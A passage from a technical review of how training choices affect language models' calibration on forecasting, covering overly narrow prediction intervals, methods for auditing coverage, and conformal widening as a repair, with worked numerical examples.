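Training on a less noisy target can help. Levy trained small models to match the prices of 512 busy Polymarket questions instead of their eventual outcomes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to imitate a market, but weaker evidence that it can forecast, because the same kind of price was used for both training and testing. Xu and colleagues describe the choice as accepting more bias in exchange for less variance, because market prices are steadier than outcomes but can be wrong.

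Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to state a team's chance of winning partway through an American football game. Rewarding the model with the Brier score against each game's actual result failed, so they replaced the result with an empirical win rate, the share of past teams in a similar position that went on to win.

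They also found that training on the final probability had made the model's written reasoning incoherent. To prevent this, they had one version answer directly and blocked the updates from changing the reasoning in another. The version that answered directly was as well calibrated as the betting market. A simple table of past results achieved the same Brier score, so the experiment is better evidence that the method can teach calibration than that the model added forecasting skill.

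Models can sometimes learn from single outcomes despite the noise. Bereket and Leskovec's models became well calibrated on them once the division was removed, and so did some of Turtel and colleagues' models. Football may be harder because every play in a game shares the same final result, so thousands of plays contain far fewer independent outcomes.

Using an empirical rate as the target also makes the division harmless, because the algorithm then divides all the rewards for a question by a number that doesn't depend on what happened. A developer could do the same for ranges by scoring tomorrow's interval against demand on, say, 200 similar past days and using the average score as the reward. The best answer would then be the range that holds the middle 90% of those days. This works only where similar cases exist, and the model would learn nothing about what makes tomorrow unusual.

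Training can also adjust a range without changing the reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) lets calibration affect only the stated confidence, as does a variant that Damani and colleagues tried with a Brier reward. With ranges, the interval score would affect only the two numbers. That would protect the reasoning, but the model could not learn from the score to reason better about its uncertainty.

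### When the reward ignores confidence

Leaving out the division doesn't help if the reward contains no score for uncertainty. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with a reward for correct answers only, leaving out both the division and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Accuracy rose, but the models' confidence, meaning the probability they gave to their own words, separated right answers from wrong ones less well than before.

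Wang and colleagues' repair compares right and wrong answers to the same question and makes the largest updates where the model was more confident in the wrong one. It also ignores some answers that may have been right by luck or wrong by a small slip. On a 2025 mathematics competition, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO had a 54% chance of being more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. With the repair, the chance was 79%, and accuracy was about the same or better.

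This measure depends only on the order of the answers, so a good result doesn't show that the confidence levels are right. The same is true of a good result for the critic in CARE-PPO.

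## How can narrowing be detected and repaired after training?

A developer can check whether a finished model's ranges are too narrow by asking it many questions with known answers and counting how often its ranges contain the answer, as Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues did in *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025). Their benchmark, FermiEval, has 1,000 estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten (10^13 for the pennies), and a model gives its range as two whole powers of ten.

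They tested small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and one of xAI's cheaper Grok models. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's intervals covered 63% of the answers at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

The interval scores also suggest this. Averaged over the three models, they were 29.3, 59.5 and 292.7 at the three levels, almost exactly proportional to the score's penalty for a miss (20, 40 and 200 points per power of ten outside the range). So on average the answers lay just as far outside the 99% ranges as the 90% ranges, unless the 99% ranges were more than ten times as wide.

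### Coverage in 2026

Newer models still tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Qin and Andriushchenko found that three models widened their ranges when asked for 95% instead of 80%, but not by enough, so their coverage fell further short of the target at the higher level. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for population statistics such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because at least one prompt asked for a "95% confidence interval", which could also refer to a survey's sampling error.

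*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, forecast business figures for a simulated food delivery company. The models' 80% intervals contained the outcome 44.8% of the time. Narrowness may not explain the whole shortfall, because the models often analysed the wrong quantity, and an interval of sensible width around the wrong quantity will still miss. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), 80% intervals for the results of machine-learning experiments contained between 45.8% and 53.5% of the outcomes.

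Some current models do much better on other questions. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well six models predicted the results of economics studies from their published plans. Five models' 80% intervals, including GPT-6 Astra's, covered between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results. Only GPT-5.1, at 65.3%, was clearly below 80%. The prompt told the models to allow for both their uncertainty about the effect and the study's sampling error, which may have helped. Because coverage can differ this much between kinds of question, a developer can't assume that coverage measured on one kind will hold on another.

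### Why low coverage doesn't reveal the cause

Epstein and colleagues tested only finished models, not the same models before preference training, so their results can't show whether raters' preferences narrowed the ranges or the ranges were already too narrow.

Other studies have compared models before and after further training, but most did not ask for ranges. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six pretrained models with versions tuned to follow instructions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but also raised calibration error by 13.1%.

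Preference training may not be the main cause of narrowing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' repeated answers were from the distribution they were supposed to follow, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). Instruction tuning increased the distance by 0.15 for a Llama model trained on human preferences, but by 0.26 for a Mistral model whose public description mentions only training on example answers.

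In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave pretrained and instruction-tuned Llama models the rising part of simulated epidemics and asked for five quantiles of later case numbers. Instruction tuning made the forecasts worse, and for the larger model it raised the CRPS at least tenfold on 63% of the epidemics at the longest horizon. But narrowing may not be the cause. Across a wider set of models, the more capable ones did worse because they extrapolated the growth and set their upper quantiles too high. Merrill and colleagues also point out that instruction tuning combines preference training with other stages.

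*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) used a better design for isolating the cause, comparing one Mistral model at three stages: after pretraining, after training on example answers, and after training on preferences. It measured the calibration of answers rather than intervals, but a developer who had saved a model at the same three stages could ask each version for 90% intervals on the same questions. A drop in coverage between the last two versions would point to preference training as the cause.

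### Auditing a model's ranges

An audit should test several confidence levels, such as 50%, 80%, 90% and 95%, because a model that gives nearly the same range at every level can look well calibrated at one of them. GPT-4o-mini might have looked well calibrated if Epstein and colleagues had tested only 60% intervals. The audit should also use the same wording as users will. In Qin and Andriushchenko's benchmark, GPT-5.4's coverage was 75% when it was prompted for 90% intervals and 68% when the prompt named no level.

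With 500 independent questions, the standard error of coverage at the 90% level is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points. For smaller groups, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports using the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion. In simulations with 15 yes-or-no results, 95% Wilson intervals contained the true rate 95.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for intervals made by resampling the data. If 450 of 500 ranges contain the answer, the 95% Wilson interval for coverage is 87.1% to 92.3%.

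Repeated forecasts of the same outcome add less information than forecasts of new ones. The models in Argo-Bench made 4,553 forecasts of only 98 quantities. If forecasts of the same quantity all hit or missed together, the standard error of the hit rate would be 5 percentage points instead of 0.7.

The audit should count misses above and below the range separately, since the two should be equally common. Hobor and colleagues found that on one set of health questions, the models' median estimate was 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. Widening such ranges would raise coverage, but shifting them upward would raise it with less added width.

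Next, the developer should sort the ranges by stated width and calculate coverage in each group. Coverage can be correct on average even when the ranges for hard questions are too narrow. In *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026), one method's ranges covered 88.6% of the effects overall but only 65.4% in the worst region of the data. With 500 ranges in five groups, each group's standard error is about 3 points, so this check would detect only large differences.

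The groups must depend on something known before the outcome. Qin and Andriushchenko instead grouped questions by the size of the true answer. Coverage was above 80% for most models on answers between 1 and 10, but below 65% on answers above 100,000. Even honest ranges would show some of this pattern, because an unexpectedly large outcome is more likely to fall in the top group and also more likely to lie above its range. For the same reason, the grid forecaster's honest 90% interval covers none of the days when demand exceeds 120 megawatts.

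Finally, the developer can multiply the width of every range by the same factor, keeping the centres fixed. She tries factors from perhaps 0.5 to 10, picks the one with the best average interval score, and checks it on questions she didn't use to choose it. A factor clearly above 1 means the ranges were too narrow. If the questions involve very different scales, she should work with logarithms.

This test needs a proper score. Tomitsuka and colleagues treated each model's forecast as its true belief and looked for other reports with a better expected score. Under a common skill score, which divides by a reference forecast's score and sets negative results to zero, a narrower range would have improved the expected score for 71.9% of the forecasts. A developer who chose the factor with that skill score could easily leave the ranges too narrow.

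### A worked audit

Suppose half the questions are easy, with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, and half are hard, with one of 40. One model has cut every honest 90% interval to 60% of its width. Another gives honest ranges for the easy questions but a single number for the hard ones. With normal beliefs and correct centres, an audit should find:

| Model | Easy: width and coverage | Hard: width and coverage | Overall coverage | Average interval score | Best factor |
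|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 33, 90% | 132, 90% | 90% | 103 | 1 |
| Every range cut to 60% | 20, 68% | 79, 68% | 68% | 135 | 1.67 |
| Hard ranges cut to a point | 33, 90% | 0, 0% | 45% | 340 | 1 |

The best factor exactly reverses the shortening in the evenly shortened ranges. It is 1 for the collapsed ranges, the same as if nothing were wrong, because multiplying a width of zero by any number leaves it at zero. Only the coverage figures reveal the collapse, so the factor can't replace them.

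Real results may lie between these two cases. The developer can compare the factor that gives the best score with the factor that brings coverage to 90%. If all the ranges shrank evenly, the two factors should agree. In Gneiting and Raftery's air pressure forecasts, the factors were 1.72 and 2.11, a sign that the widths didn't fully track the uncertainty.

### Conformal adjustment

Epstein and colleagues repaired the ranges with conformal adjustment, which uses a set of calibration questions to find how far each end has to move. For a range from l to u and a true answer y, they calculate

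s = max(l − y, y − u).

The score s is the distance from the correct answer to the nearer end of the model's range, counted as negative when the answer is inside the range. If the range is 95 to 105, s is 7 for an answer of 112 and −3 for an answer of 102. The developer calculates s for all n calibration questions, sorts the values from lowest to highest, and takes the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the target coverage. She then subtracts that value from the lower end of every new range and adds it to the upper end.

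With 500 calibration questions and a 90% target, the position is 0.9 × 501, which rounds up to 451. If the 451st value is 11.4, a new range of 95 to 105 becomes 83.6 to 116.4. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) points out that the value can also be negative, in which case the ranges shrink.

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) proves that the adjusted ranges reach the target if the calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new question's s is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking. The adjusted range contains the answer if s is among the lowest 451, and the chance of that is at least 451/501, or just over 90%. The proof doesn't depend on how good the model's original ranges were.

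In FermiEval, the adjustment brought coverage close to the target at every level and improved every model's interval score:

| Model | 90%, before and after | 95%, before and after | 99%, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.0 → 21.6 | 63.7 → 43.6 | 321.9 → 122.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 → 20.8 | 55.6 → 42.7 | 237.6 → 109.0 |
| Grok | 28.9 → 23.3 | 59.3 → 42.6 | 318.6 → 125.3 |

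These scores are in powers of ten, so a score above 100 is still very poor. The repaired 99% ranges or the few remaining misses must have been enormous. With 500 calibration questions, the 99% adjustment is the fifth-largest value of s, so a few very bad answers determine how much the method widens every range, including the range for the pennies.

### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a developer's single set can fall above or below the target. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) used conformal prediction to choose sets of answer options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. Across simulated splits of the English questions, coverage with the Qwen model mostly ranged from 86% to 93.5%.

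Small calibration sets cause a further problem at high coverage levels. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 questions for each model and subject, but a 95% target needs at least 19, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of questions. With 30, the most they had in any group, the worst question alone determines the correction.

Exchangeability fails if new questions differ from the calibration questions, for example because users ask about other subjects or the world changes. In Argo-Bench, the 80% intervals from a simple forecast of no change contained 21 of 32 outcomes outside December but only 15 of 44 in December, when holiday orders rose. A correction based on the earlier months would probably have been too small for December.

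The average can also hide errors in both directions, because this form of the adjustment adds the same amount to every range. Hobor and colleagues instead multiply each stated width by a common factor, which suits ranges that have all shrunk in proportion. They describe the necessary expansion as two to five times, but their formula extends the new range by that many full widths on each side of the estimate, so the repaired ranges are 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals. The table applies both methods to the two damaged models from the worked audit:

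| Damage and repair | Easy: width and coverage | Hard: width and coverage | Overall coverage | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to 60%, then multiplied by 1.67 | 33, 90% | 132, 90% | 90% | 103 |
| Cut to 60%, then 13.9 added to each end | 48, 98% | 107, 82% | 90% | 112 |
| Hard ranges cut to a point, then 51.3 added to each end | 135, 100% | 103, 80% | 90% | 157 |

All three repairs reach 90% coverage, but only the first recovers the honest ranges. In the last row, the easy questions have wider ranges than the hard ones.

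### What widening can't restore

Widening a model's intervals works when their widths still indicate which answers are more uncertain. A width bonus added to the interval score shortens the range by the same factor for every forecaster whose beliefs are normally distributed, so a developer could reverse the narrowing without knowing the size of the bonus. Current models' widths do give some indication of uncertainty. Vivalt found that wider ranges tended to accompany larger errors, as did Qin and Andriushchenko.

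Other rewards remove the information about uncertainty that a correction would need. Under the hit-and-width rule, forecasters with very different uncertainty can give ranges of almost the same width, so a developer correcting the ranges couldn't reliably tell them apart by stated width. If the uncertain answers alone had collapsed to single numbers, she could replace each one with a wide default range, but she couldn't recover which of them were more uncertain.

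Extra width can also end up on the wrong questions. In one *Predictive Credit* experiment, the average width of ranges for a model's log loss, a measure of its error, grew from 0.295 to 2.796, but coverage rose only from 48.8% to 51.3%. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that conformal adjustment gives better coverage on each kind of question when the original quantiles are more accurate.

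A model may still hold information about its uncertainty that its stated range leaves out. Epstein and colleagues built new ranges from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to different powers of ten as the first token of its answer, without using any calibration questions. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels, respectively. The interval score improved at the 95% and 99% levels but got worse at 90%.

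They also suggest that a model uses only a random slice of its full distribution each time it answers. If the slice always holds 65% of the probability, a 99% interval can cover only about 64%. They prove that, under this theory, a developer could recover the 90% interval of the full distribution by asking many times and taking the 5% quantile of the lower ends and the 95% quantile of the upper ends. They didn't test this repair, and it works only if the answers vary a good deal. Vivalt found that repeated forecasts of the same effect had a correlation of 97% on average. Those were forecasts of the mean, but if the ends of ranges are as stable, asking repeatedly will add little width.

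A developer can check whether each of these signals predicts the size of the model's errors on held-out questions. If none does, she can still reach 90% coverage on average by giving similar questions equally wide ranges. To make the widths informative, however, she would have to retrain the model or use a separate model to estimate its errors.
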